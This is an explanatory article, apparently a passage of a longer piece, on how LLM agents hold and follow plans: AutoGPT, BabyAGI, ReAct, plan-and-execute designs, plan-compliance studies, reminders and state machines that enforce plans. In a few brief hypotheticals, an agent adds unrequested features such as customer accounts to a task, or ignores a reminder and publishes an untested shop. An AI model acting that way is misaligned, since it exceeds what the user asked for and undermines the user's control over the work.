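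Xiao also complained that AutoGPT had no way to turn a successful series of steps into something reusable. An agent that had spent $14.40 finding a recipe for Christmas would have to spend it again to find one for Thanksgiving. The settings file saved the agent's goals between runs but not the steps it had used to reach them.

BabyAGI had a similar reputation. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* found that it had limited ability to do specific tasks beyond making lists, though some users had got it to write and test code with a lot of help. The model could change the sequence of tasks after each one, so the article's description of BabyAGI as planning a whole sequence at once and then acting on it applies at most to the first to-do list.

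### What became of the two projects

Nakajima has moved the original BabyAGI to an archive, according to the README copied in Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI*. He reused the name for an experimental program that writes and stores its own functions. On the newer *BabyAGI* page, he writes that trying to extend the original convinced him that the best route to a general agent was "the simplest thing that can build itself". The new design addresses a problem close to Xiao's complaint about recipes, because a function written for one request is available for the next.

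AutoGPT grew into a platform on which people assemble agents from ready-made parts. Its later README describes how users connect blocks that each perform a single action. A person can therefore set the order of work in advance, whereas the model used to improvise it in its plan.

VIPS's teaching page *BabyAGI (Original 2023)* says that the script didn't solve real problems well but taught thousands of developers how to build an agent from a task list and a loop. It lists CrewAI and LangGraph among the later frameworks that BabyAGI influenced. Codex still resends a stored goal to the model during a run, as BabyAGI and AutoGPT did, but its model can leave the task list unchanged, whereas BabyAGI forced a rewrite after every task. Codex starts no further round of work once a goal's budget is used up, while BabyAGI could run until someone stopped it.

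Some AutoGPT users were already keeping goals in their own files. In *autogpt*, CatsMeow492 filled the list of goals with instructions to reread a file containing the real goals, check a file of outside advice at least every ten cycles, and write lessons in another file. The user could then change the goals or add advice during a run. However, the model could fail to open the file, whereas AutoGPT automatically put its own list of goals into every prompt.

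Nakajima changed the queue in BabyCatAGI, a follow-up of about 300 lines. According to E2B, the model creates the tasks only once, at the start, and the program then works through them. Each task can name earlier tasks that it depends on, and the program supplies their results. With these changes, the model in the weather run could have averaged the temperatures it had already reported, and the queue could not have grown from five tasks to nine. But the agent no longer had a regular chance to revise the list when a result showed that the first plan was wrong, a problem it shared with other planners that write the whole plan before acting.

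## Scratchpads and plan-and-execute agents

AutoGPT's plans existed only in the model's earlier replies, while BabyCatAGI stored a list of tasks and worked through it. Most later agents keep their plans in one of these two ways. In a ReAct loop, the model writes down its reasoning, acts and reads the result, and any plan is part of the transcript. In a plan-and-execute agent, one model call writes a list of steps, the program stores it, and other calls carry out the steps. The choice affects which observations can change the plan.

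### The plan as part of the transcript

A scratchpad is text in which a model writes intermediate results before giving its answer. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to add numbers this way. For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, and can then read the carry when it adds the next digits. The training examples used numbers with up to eight digits. On numbers with nine or ten digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while models with one improved as they got larger.

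A scratchpad preserves intermediate results, but it doesn't check the steps between them, as *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A model that writes down the wrong carry in an arithmetic problem will probably continue from it.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) brought the same idea to agents. It enlarges the set *A* of actions an agent can take, such as searching or clicking, to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the set of all possible texts. An action from *L*, called a thought, has no effect on the outside world but stays in the context, where later calls can use it. A thought may break the goal into parts, record progress or change the plan.

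```
context ← goal
repeat
    thought, action ← model(context)
    if action is "finish": return the answer
    observation ← execute(action)
    context ← context + thought + action + observation
```

Yao and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving objects in a simulated house. PaLM-540B completed 71% of the games with the best prompt that included thoughts and 45% with the best prompt that didn't. Without thoughts, the model tended to divide the goal badly or lose track of where things were. *ReAct* attributes the improvement to mixing reasoning with acting, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced it to the worked examples in the prompt, which closely resembled the test games.

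ReAct agents also got stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions. This was a frequent error on questions that required several Wikipedia searches, where reasoning errors made up 47% of the failures that Yao and colleagues examined.

### Planner, executor and replanner

By May 2023, prompts were growing because agents had to carry more history and more instructions about tools. LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2023) responded by separating planning from action, an idea it took partly from BabyAGI. A planner writes the steps, and an executor handles one step at a time. The executor was itself a ReAct agent, with the step as its objective. LangChain's first version planned once and never returned to the plan, but LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2024) describes a version with a replanner:

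```
plan ← planner(goal)
done ← empty
repeat
    step   ← first item in plan
    result ← executor(goal, step)
    done   ← done + (step, result)
    plan or answer ← replanner(goal, plan, done)
until there is an answer or the rounds run out
```

The replanner either answers the user or writes a new list. In LangChain OpenTutorial's version, the prompt limits the new list to steps that still need doing, and the program keeps finished steps and their results in a separate field. CloudWeGo's *Plan-Execute Agent*, the documentation for another software framework, describes the limit on rounds.

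### One trip in both designs

Suppose the potter wants to visit a ceramics fair in Faenza, Italy. An agent has to arrange a return flight to nearby Bologna, two nights in a hotel and a €20 ticket to the fair, for at most €600 in total. The flight costs €180, but hotels in Faenza turn out to charge €260 a night during the fair.

A ReAct agent might begin with the thought that it needs a flight, a hotel and a ticket. It buys the flight, searches for hotels and reads the price. In its next thought, it can work out that the trip would cost €720 and decide to look in Bologna, where a room costs €110 a night and the total comes to €420. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes this as a self-correction mechanism, since an unexpected observation can redirect the next step without outside help. The run takes seven model calls: three for searches, three for purchases and one for the final answer.

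The model could also respond to the price by cutting a night or deciding that €720 is close enough. The loop treats all these thoughts alike, so the program can't distinguish a better way to reach the goal from a change of goal.

Suppose a planner writes three steps: book a flight, book a hotel in Faenza, and buy a ticket. If the plan is fixed, the executor for the hotel step has the potter's request but not the price of the flight. Two nights at €260 come to €520, which is less than €600, so the executor books the room. Every step succeeds, but the agent spends €720 in nine calls.

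With a replanner, the price of the flight can change the plan. After the first step, the replanner rewrites the second as "book a hotel in Faenza for at most €400". The executor finds nothing at that price, so the replanner changes the town to Bologna. The trip again costs €420, but the run takes 15 calls, five by the planner and replanner and ten by the executor.

LangChain's 2023 article gives the larger number of calls as the design's main drawback, while its 2024 article says the design can be faster and cheaper. Both can be right, because a small model can make the executor's ten calls. Each of those calls has a short context, whereas the ReAct agent processes the whole transcript on every call.

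### What the variants fix in advance

*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the instruction "Let's think step by step" with one to devise a plan and then carry it out. On six sets of arithmetic problems, this raised GPT-3's average accuracy from 70.4% to 72.9%, and a version with more detailed instructions reached 76.7%. The plan is only a list of subtasks, written in the same reply as the solution. The model uses no tools, so it receives no observations that could require a change of plan. Despite its name, Plan-and-Solve is therefore closer to a scratchpad than to a plan-and-execute agent.

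ReWOO, short for "reasoning without observation", plans every tool call before the first one runs. Where a step needs an earlier result, the planner writes a placeholder. For the trip, #E1 could stand for the list of flights, and the next step would be to book the cheapest flight in #E1. The program fills in the placeholders as results arrive. A final model call, the solver, then reads all the steps and results and writes the answer.

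Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, worked out how much reading this saves. Let *F* be the number of tokens in the question, instructions and examples, *s* the number that each step adds, and *k* the number of steps. In simplified form, the input tokens are:

ReAct: *kF* + *s* · *k*(*k* − 1)/2

ReWOO: about 2*F* + *ks*

With ten steps, *F* = 1,000 and *s* = 500, ReAct reads 32,500 tokens and ReWOO 7,000. Across six benchmarks with GPT-3.5, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct on average and was 4.4 percentage points more accurate. Part of this advantage was due to the technology of the time. In 18 of 100 sampled ReAct failures, the model had reached its limit of 4,096 tokens, which is tiny by current standards. Many agent frameworks now also support prompt caching, which makes repeated text cheaper to process.

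Xu and colleagues then made every tool return "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 40.8% to zero, and ReWOO's from 42.4% to 13.2%. They had noticed that when one tool failed, ReAct often tried another and then went back to the first, until it ran out of tokens. ReWOO avoided such loops because it couldn't change its plan when a tool failed. But for the same reason, it would book the €520 hotel. It also works poorly in unfamiliar places. To put a vase in a safe without knowing where the vase is, the planner would have to list every drawer and shelf in advance.

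LLMCompiler's planner produces a dependency graph, which records which tasks need the results of others. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, give the example of working out how much Microsoft's market value must grow to exceed Apple's. The searches for the two companies' values don't depend on each other, so the program runs them at the same time and starts the calculation when both have finished. When all the tasks in a graph are done, a model call known as the joiner either answers or requests another graph from the planner. On a film recommendation task with eight independent searches, LLMCompiler averaged 5.5 seconds and ReAct 20.5, and LLMCompiler cost 6.7 times less.

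Planning ahead also prevented some hasty choices. In a simulated web shop, GPT-4 bought a suitable product in 55.6% of cases with LLMCompiler and 35.2% with ReAct. The ReAct agent tended to choose before it had enough information, while LLMCompiler opened all ten search results first. However, LLMCompiler had been given a tool that opens every result, so the planner may not account for the whole difference.

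Plan-and-Act fixes very little, because its planner rewrites the plan after every action. Its main contribution is to train the planner. Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-and-Act*, had a model work backwards from successful runs on websites to the plans that would have led to them, and then generate thousands of similar plans as training data. They tested the result on 165 web tasks:

| Planner, with the same trained executor | Tasks completed |
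|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | 36.97% |
| Untrained | 23.63% |
| Trained, plan fixed at the start | 43.63% |
| Trained, new plan after every action | 53.94% |

Erdogan and colleagues found that an untrained planner was worse than none, which they attributed to plans that didn't fit the websites and confused the executor. Replanning after every action added about ten points, although the planner also had extra training for it. Replanning let the planner update the plan with what the agent had learned. When the task was to follow a project's top contributor, the first plan could only include a step to identify that person, but a later one could include the name. Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge that replanning after every action is slow, and suggest letting the executor decide when it is needed.

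The potter's trip shows how these choices affect spending and the number of language-model calls. The counts assume that the tools use no language model and that LLMCompiler's planner delays the purchases until it has compared prices.

| Design | Model calls | Spent | When the hotel price can change the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7 | €420 | In the next thought |
| Plan-and-execute, fixed plan | 9 | €720 | Never |
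| Plan-and-execute with replanner | 15 | €420 | When the executor reports back |
| ReWOO | 2 | €720 | Never |
| LLMCompiler | 6 | €420 | When the first graph is finished |
| Plan-and-Act | 14 | €420 | Straight after the search |

### What agents use in 2026

ReAct has outlasted most of its rivals as the basic agent loop. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found variations of ReAct in all of them. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) also classifies the loops of Codex and OpenCode as ReAct. Many agents have added planning to it. All four agents from model providers in *Harness Engineering* have a plan mode, which the study describes as "plan-execute grafted onto ReAct". LangChain now offers Deep Agents, a package with the usual tool-calling loop and optional task planning.

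*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) keeps the ReAct loop but adds a separate thinking call without tools, because models tend to act too soon when tools are available. Its program also pauses for the user's approval when it detects repeated tool calls, a long-standing weakness of ReAct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends ReAct for exploratory work and plan-and-execute for well-defined tasks or tight budgets. A hybrid uses a high-level plan and runs a ReAct loop inside each step, much as LangChain's executor did in 2023.

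Separate planners remain common in research. REAPER, a game-playing agent described in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), gives its executor one subtask at a time, along with the results of earlier subtasks. This would have given the hotel executor the price of the flight. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested separate planners with recent models on MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. GPT-5.6-terra solved 31.4% of the tasks alone in a ReAct loop and 38.6% with GPT-5.6-sol as its planner. Some of this gain may come from adding a second model rather than from separating planning from execution.

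### Keeping observations away from the planner

Separating the planner from the executor can make an agent more consistent because most observations never reach the planner. In the trading experiments, models tended to continue whatever pattern their history contained. Xu and colleagues also found that ReAct sometimes strayed from the original question once a run had more than four steps. If the potter's coding agent spends forty steps repairing a login library, those steps fill the executor's context, but the replanner may receive only the line "login library repaired", which gives it much less of a pattern to continue. If the plan is fixed, the repair cannot change the remaining steps.

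This protection weakens each time the replanner runs. Plan-and-Act's planner reads the current web page and the earlier actions after every step, so it is exposed to much of the same content as the executor. An agent that rarely replans has a steadier plan but is more likely to book the €520 hotel.

Even with a stable plan, the executor has to interpret each step. An executor told to "book a return flight" may choose the cheapest one, which may land after the last train to Faenza. The hotel step can then succeed and still leave the potter with a room she can't reach on the first night. Each choice fits its own step, but together they defeat the purpose of the trip. With a single ReAct transcript, the model would at least have had the arrival time in its context when it chose the hotel.

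Li and colleagues found that planners and executors often disagree about the current state of a puzzle. They had both models describe the state by filling in the same form, and in 85% of the failed runs they analysed, the two contradicted each other at least once. In one box-pushing puzzle, the executor misread a box's position as one column further right than it was, pushed right twice instead of once, and made the puzzle unsolvable. Contradictions also appeared in 82.9% of the runs in which the executor had tried to carry out every step it was given.

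Giving the two GPT-5.6 models correct facts about the puzzle raised success from 47.2% to 84.1%. Correct facts would help almost any agent, so this gain overstates the value of agreement. In a better test, the models saw where their answers conflicted, but not which answer was right, and could discuss the conflict. This raised success on MiniGrid from 38.6% to 54.4% but required extra calls.

The executor's understanding of the situation can also determine whether replanning happens. When a step was impossible, GPT-5.6-sol as executor handed control back in only 0.4% of its first responses, compared with 94.5% when its prompt included the relevant facts. A replanner that runs only when the executor reports a problem may therefore never run when the plan most needs changing.

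A more detailed plan leaves the executor less to interpret. The plans in *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) specify individual actions and their arguments, which the executor follows in order. But the planner must then know these details in advance, and a general-purpose executor may still not follow the order. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) found this when they gave plans to ReAct agents in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*

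## How closely agents follow a plan held in the prompt

An executor can skip or reorder steps whenever its plan is only advisory text in the prompt. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured how often this happens in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold for fixing bugs. SWE-agent's standard prompt contains a plan with four phases:

- Navigation: find and read the relevant files.
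- Reproduction: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
- Patch: edit the code.
- Validation: run that test again and write others to check the fix.

The researchers ran four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) with this plan and seven variations on it. Most runs used 497 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from real GitHub projects. The rest used 31 from SWE-bench Pro, which is harder and less likely to overlap with the models' training data.

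### Scoring a run against its plan

A program sorts the agent's actions into four phases. For example, opening a file counts as navigation. Running a newly written test counts as reproduction before the first edit to the code and as validation afterwards. Running the project's existing tests doesn't count as any phase. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels matched the program's almost perfectly.

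Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan, *m* their number and *S* the set of phases that occur in the run, planned or not. Liu and colleagues define three measures:

coverage = |Φ ∩ *S*| / *m*

order = *L* / *m*

fidelity = *m* / |Φ ∪ *S*|

Here *L* is the largest number of planned phases whose first occurrences are in the plan's order. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

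In one run, the agent wrote a test to reproduce the bug at step 1, first looked through the code at step 5, first edited it at step 8 and validated the patch at step 10. All four of the plan's phases occur and no others do, so coverage and fidelity are both 1. The plan's order is navigation, reproduction, patch and validation. The last three are in the right order, but navigation comes too late, so the order score is 3/4. Compliance is (1 × 3/4 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91.

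That is a high score for an agent that started testing before it had read the code, and the run failed to fix the bug. Another agent went from navigation to a patch and then stopped. Its coverage and order are each 2/4, because skipping a phase lowers both, and its compliance is 0.63. Returning to an earlier phase does not lower the score. One unplanned kind of activity lowers fidelity to 4/5, whether it takes up one step or fifty. The score also doesn't reflect how well the agent carried out each phase, so a useless test counts as much as a good one.

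### Trained habits and the written plan

The table gives the main result for each version of the plan on SWE-bench Verified.

| Plan in the prompt | Main result |
|---|---|
| Standard | Compliance differed widely between models |
| None | All four models fixed fewer bugs |
| Reproduction removed | All four models fixed fewer bugs |
| Validation removed | GPT-5 mini did much worse, DeepSeek-V3 only slightly |
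| Existing tests added at the start and end | DeepSeek-V3 did worse, while GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small changed little |
| Closing summary added | Little change, except for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch moved before reproduction | Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first |
| Standard, repeated every five steps | All four models fixed more bugs |

Devstral-small nearly always went through the standard phases in order, but also did a lot of unplanned work, such as running existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan, with a fidelity of 0.99, but often skipped phases or changed their order. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction phase for easy bugs and followed the plan more closely for hard ones. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least. Adding a closing summary to the plan hardly changed the first three models' compliance. With the summary added, their successful runs had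 compliance scores of 0.92 (Devstral-small), 0.81 (DeepSeek-V3) and 0.76 (GPT-5 mini).

With no plan in the prompt, Devstral-small still went through most of the four phases in order. GPT-5 mini did much the same but often skipped reproduction, while the DeepSeek models tended to go straight from navigation to a patch and skip testing. Liu and colleagues attribute these default routines to training. Removing the plan hurt Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini little, because their default routines already resembled it. It hurt DeepSeek-R1 the most, although that model had followed the plan least. A plan can therefore help even a model that doesn't carry out every step.

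An incomplete plan could be worse than none. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less often when the plan omitted the reproduction phase than when they had no plan. The shorter plan seems to have suppressed a useful habit without replacing it. DeepSeek-R1's results probably overstate the harm. In 349 runs with the reproduction phase removed, it wrote its tool calls in the wrong format until the run ended. It did the same in 413 runs where the only change was to the closing summary, so its failures may have little to do with the quality of the plan.

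Liu and colleagues conclude that adding a phase to the plan helps only when it fits how the model already works. Their evidence that a poorly matched phase does harm is stronger than their evidence that a well-matched one helps. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't normally run existing tests. When the plan included running them, it focused heavily on setting up the test environment and fixed fewer bugs. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small already ran those tests, but they also fixed slightly fewer bugs with the longer plan, which the researchers attribute to chance.

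Chance is a serious problem in such comparisons. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and found that GPT-5 mini had the same outcome each time on 401 of the 497 bugs, and Devstral-small on only 308. The results of many tasks therefore varied even with the same goal, plan and model. When they kept only the bugs with stable outcomes, their main findings held, but some small differences disappeared. For example, moving the patch before reproduction had raised DeepSeek-V3's total from 191 bugs to 196, but on the stable bugs its success rate went from 38.3% to 38%.

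On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average across the models and plans. The DeepSeek models in particular often kept reading and editing code without reaching validation. The researchers suggest this is because the bugs were harder and the models were less likely to have seen them in training, but the comparison can't separate these causes. It also covers only 31 bugs, each chosen because at least one of the models could fix it with the standard plan.

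### Repeating the plan during a run

SWE-agent's plan appears once, at the top of a growing context. A language model computes each new token from weighted mixtures of the earlier ones. The weights in each mixture add up to one, so each added log can reduce the weight on the plan, though the model can still give a large weight to a distant sentence.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for fading inside the model. They had Llama-3.1-70B write a plan near the start of 80 household tasks in ALFWorld. They then fed the model the history of each run with and without the exchange that contained the plan, and recorded its internal activations just before each action. If **h**₁ and **h**₂ are the two vectors of activations, the difference is

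1 − cos(**h**₁, **h**₂)

which is zero when the vectors point the same way. The average was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second.

After the first action, both histories included a thought and an action that the model had produced with the plan in its context. Some of the plan's content was therefore present in both, so this fourfold drop doesn't mean that the model had forgotten its plan. In an exploratory test of Qwen3-32B with thinking, the difference instead grew during the run, to about 0.13.

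Re-injection counters fading by putting the plan back near the end of the context. Manus, a general-purpose agent, needed about 50 tool calls for a typical task in 2025. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), by one of Manus's developers, explains that the agent kept a checklist in `todo.md` and rewrote it as it completed each item. Each rewrite copied the remaining objectives into the newest part of the context. The developers used this technique, which Ji calls recitation, to try to avoid the "lost-in-the-middle" problem, in which models make poor use of text far from either end of a long context.

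Adding a fresh copy at the end is also cheaper than editing the original, since prompt caching only covers the text before the first change. Ji reports that Claude Sonnet cost $0.30 per million tokens for cached text and $3 for new text at the time. Ji presents recitation as a lesson from experience and does not compare runs with and without the file. Manus's scaffold has since changed, according to Schmid (2025) in a follow-up article, *Context Engineering for AI Agents*.

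In Manus, the model wrote its own reminders, but in other scaffolds the program inserts them. Claude Code originally had a to-do list tool called `TodoWrite`. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) reports that the model often forgot what it had to do even with the list, so the developers made the program insert a reminder of the goal every five turns.

The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* gets a reminder only when the program detects one of eight situations. These include trying to finish with items still open on the list and making five or more reads in a row. The reminder arrives as a user message just before the next model call. It only repeats existing instructions, and the program limits how often each type of reminder can appear. This saves tokens and puts the instruction close to the decision it concerns, but the program can only react to problems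 its developers anticipated.

Liu and colleagues tested the simplest kind of reminder, repeating the whole standard plan every five steps. All four models fixed more bugs, including among bugs with stable outcomes, but compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others. If models had skipped phases mainly because the plan faded, repeating it should have reduced skipping in all of them. GPT-5 mini more likely left out reproduction because of its training, which a reminder doesn't change.

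The reminders must then have helped partly in ways that the compliance score doesn't measure. Liu and colleagues observed that the reminders kept agents from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated directories. None of the eight settings repeated the goal alone, so it isn't clear whether the agents benefited from the plan's steps or would have benefited from any reminder of the task.

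A plan also can't replace the history it came from. Mehta and Datta compared ways of shortening an agent's context in ALFWorld, with 150 runs of Llama-3.1-70B for each:

| What the model kept | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
| System prompt and last four messages | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the plan | 20.7% |
| The same, plus reminders when a detector predicted fading | 24.7% |

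The last agent received about six reminders per run. An agent looking for a vase needs to know which drawers it has already opened, and the original plan doesn't contain that information. The study reports no significance tests and presents the comparison as descriptive, but the gap between full and shortened histories is much larger than any gain from the plan.

### Experiments that remove the to-do list

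Some developers have since removed or replaced their agents' to-do lists. Amp's *TODOs Are Done* explains that the coding agent Amp no longer has a list because Claude Opus 4.5 could keep track of its work without one, and writing the list took time and tokens. Anthropic found that reminders made newer models stick to the list when they should have changed their plan. It replaced `TodoWrite` with a tool for tasks that can depend on one another, which the model can change or delete and which several subagents (separate model instances working on parts of a job) can share. `TodoWrite` was meant to keep a single model on track, while the new tool is mainly for coordination.

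Controlled experiments give these impressions some support. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold in which the model maintains a plan and the program adds the current version to every prompt. The program leaves the plan out of the stored conversation, so older versions don't pile up. The team then removed the planning tool, its instructions and the repeated plan, and kept everything else the same. They tested three sizes of Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model on two sets of programming tasks.

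With weaker models, the plan raised both success and cost, because the agent kept going long enough to attempt an edit. With stronger models, it barely changed success but lowered cost, mainly by cutting redundant checks after the edit. In both cases, the plan mainly changed when the agent stopped. This only partly matches Amp's experience, since Amp's developers saved time and tokens by removing the task list, while the plan made Fan and colleagues' stronger models cheaper to run.

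In *SHarP*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed parts of several agent scaffolds one at a time, using Qwen3.5-122B as the model. A shopping agent did significantly worse without the text that repeated its original task at every step (*p* = 0.023). Removing the task tracker from OpenHands, a general-purpose agent, had no significant effect (*p* = 0.161). But the shopping scaffold had 23 removable parts, so about one would appear significant by chance at the usual 0.05 threshold even if none mattered. They also tested each removal only once on each of 50 tasks.

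*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that operates desktop software and receives five kinds of message about the state of its work, one of which repeats an initial briefing. The paper reports that turning off all five lowered success by about six percentage points on 93 tasks involving several applications. The other four kinds included the remaining budget and advice after repeated failures, so the briefing may account for little of the loss.

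*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a to-do list of up to ten items, with reminders when the model hadn't updated it for several rounds. The list was one of five components added to a minimal scaffold for generating whole programs. Two of the others, structured file tools and subagents designed for the task, produced the most reliable gains.

*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) found that file tools improved agents' reliability more than written notes did. It analysed 11,700 runs, in which three models attempted 65 bug fixes ten times each under six arrangements of tools. A scratchpad and a tool for recording hypotheses had limited effect, because they rarely changed how the models reasoned. Simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files raised Qwen3Coder-30B's estimated chance of fixing the same bug nine times out of nine from 2.0%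 to 9.4%. Neither notes tool was a task list, and the program didn't repeat their contents at set times, so the result is about the effect of writing notes, not of repeating them to the model.

### What adherence can show

High adherence to a stored plan doesn't show that the plan caused the behaviour. Devstral-small followed most of the standard plan without being given it. Following the potter's plan of catalogue, basket, checkout and tests would also be weak evidence, because many agents would build a shop in that order anyway. If she asked for the checkout first because she needed to take payments at a market next week, compliance would be better evidence that the plan was guiding the agent. Comparing runs with and without the plan also helps, as does changing the plan and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes with it. By that last test, the order of the plan had little effect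 on Devstral-small.

Departing from a plan is sometimes the right choice. Without a plan, GPT-5 mini fixed 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with one, Devstral-small 28, DeepSeek-V3 23 and DeepSeek-R1 11. Most of these differences were due to chance, and among bugs with stable outcomes the counts were 4, 16, 4 and 7 respectively. Liu and colleagues found a common cause in such cases. The plan told the agent to reproduce the bug, but the agent wrote an incorrect test and then kept changing the patch to try to pass it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The researchers warn that the model may have remembered the fix from its training data, in which case skipping the test was a worse choice than the result suggests.

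Successful runs with the standard plan had significantly higher compliance for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for DeepSeek-V3. For GPT-5 mini, successful runs had lower compliance, though the difference was not significant. It followed the plan more closely on hard bugs, which it was less likely to fix. Training it to maximise compliance could therefore stop it from taking sensible shortcuts on easy bugs. Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance to monitor agents and guide training, but not as the training objective.

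Their program can recognise phases because reading, testing and editing leave distinct traces. Plans in free text are harder to score, and *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to score them. Its Goal-Plan-Action framework has a separate judge for each way an agent can fail. The plan-adherence judge reads the record of a run and checks whether the actions match each planned step. Another judge assesses plan quality, meaning whether the plan suits the goal, since an agent can follow a bad plan perfectly.

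If the agent replans, the adherence judge uses the new plan. So an agent that adds "customer accounts" to the potter's task list and then builds them could score well on adherence, and the judges of plan quality and goal fulfilment would have to catch the error.

In 59 runs by research agents, the full set of judges found 95% of the 281 errors that human experts had marked, while a single general-purpose judge found at most 54.8%. The judges' scores agreed with human scores 73.1% of the time on average. These figures cover all the judges together, so they are weak evidence of how reliable the adherence scores are. Jia and colleagues left out the adherence judge for a coding agent whose records contained no explicit plan.

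Liu and colleagues suggest that a scaffold could measure how closely the agent follows the plan during a run and send a reminder when it detects a harmful departure. The model could still ignore the reminder and publish the potter's shop before testing it.

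## Plans enforced by program code

When code enforces a plan, the program picks the next step and limits the actions available during that step. Only the program can change a task's status. Enforcement therefore doesn't depend on the model following a reminder.

### A state machine for the web shop

Many enforced plans are state machines. A state machine is always in one of a fixed set of states, and each state has a condition for moving to another. The potter's plan could look like this:

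| State | Actions the program allows | Condition for moving on | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | Read and edit files | Every product page loads | Basket |
| Basket | Read and edit files | A test order adds up correctly | Checkout |
| Checkout | Read and edit files, make test payments | A test card payment succeeds | Tests |
| Tests | Read and edit files, run tests | All tests pass | Publish |
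| Publish | Publish the site | The site is online | Finished |

The program runs the model inside this structure:

```
state ← load(state)
while state is not "finished"
    action ← model(goal, instruction[state], history)
    if action is in allowed[state]:
        result ← execute(action)
    else:
        result ← "not allowed in this state"
    history ← history + action + result
    if condition[state] holds:
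        state ← next[state]
        save(state)
```

If the model calls the publishing command during the checkout step, the program rejects the call, and the rejection appears in the model's next prompt. If the model writes "checkout finished", the state stays the same until a test payment succeeds. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes a similar loop in an agent for engineering simulations. The agent generates the operations for one step, and the next step begins only after a check has passed.

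Blocking an action doesn't change which of the remaining actions the model favours. Let *A*(*s*) be the set of allowed actions in state *s*. If the program refuses everything else and asks again with the same prompt, it executes an allowed action *a* with probability

π(*a* | *g*, *pₜ*, *hₜ*) / Σ π(*b* | *g*, *pₜ*, *hₜ*), summed over all *b* in *A*(*s*)

Suppose that during the checkout step the model would publish the site with probability 0.5, build a checkout that requires an account with probability 0.4, and build one without accounts with probability 0.1. Blocking publication raises the last two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. The model is still four times as likely to build the wrong checkout, which requires an account, and that checkout meets the condition in the table if the test buyer logs in first. In practice, the refusal to publish is added to the model's history and may shift these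 odds.

### Enforcing the order or only the limits

*StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a state machine to answer questions from a database. The program lists the tables, and the model then examines them, writes a query and checks the result. An error at any of these stages leads to a separate state with its own instruction. GPT-3.5 answered 63.7% of the questions correctly this way, compared with 50.7% in a ReAct loop.

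Wu and colleagues also rewrote the worked examples in the ReAct prompt to follow a similar workflow, which raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 57.7%. This change to the text alone achieved about half of the state machine's gain. With GPT-4, the rewritten prompt lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.9%, while the state machine raised it to 69.3%. The state machine's instructions were also shorter, at 400 tokens or fewer compared with about 2,000, so enforcement may not explain all of the difference.

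*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that code should always control looping, branching, sequencing and stopping. Its example is the task of fetching eight web pages, summarising each and writing a report. A short loop in code gets the sequence of steps right every time. If the model chooses every step instead, it makes 17 choices, and at 99% accuracy per choice, with no chance to correct a mistake, it gets all of them right only 84% of the time (0.99¹⁷).

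But models can often correct their mistakes, and a fixed order can prevent useful corrections. In *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, Lwin and Kumar (2026) had three models translate COBOL programs into Python, and varied only whether code or the model chose the order of the tools and when to retry. Average accuracy on the test cases was almost the same. Code control gave slightly better results in the worst runs, and model control used up to 3.5 times as many tokens. However, model control more often produced a program that passed every test (90.6% to 93.7%, compared with 87.2% to 91.0% under code control).

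Some scaffolds enforce limits on the model's steps but let it partly decide their order. *FlowAgent* (2025) describes some controllers that inform the model which steps are unavailable before it chooses, and others that reject an invalid step afterwards. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a monitor with a plan that a software verifier can check before the agent acts. In the paper's example, an airline agent plans to look up a reservation, calculate its age and cancel it if it is less than a day old. The airline also requires a check that the passenger hasn't already flown. The verifier finds that this check is missing and returns the plan to the model for repair.

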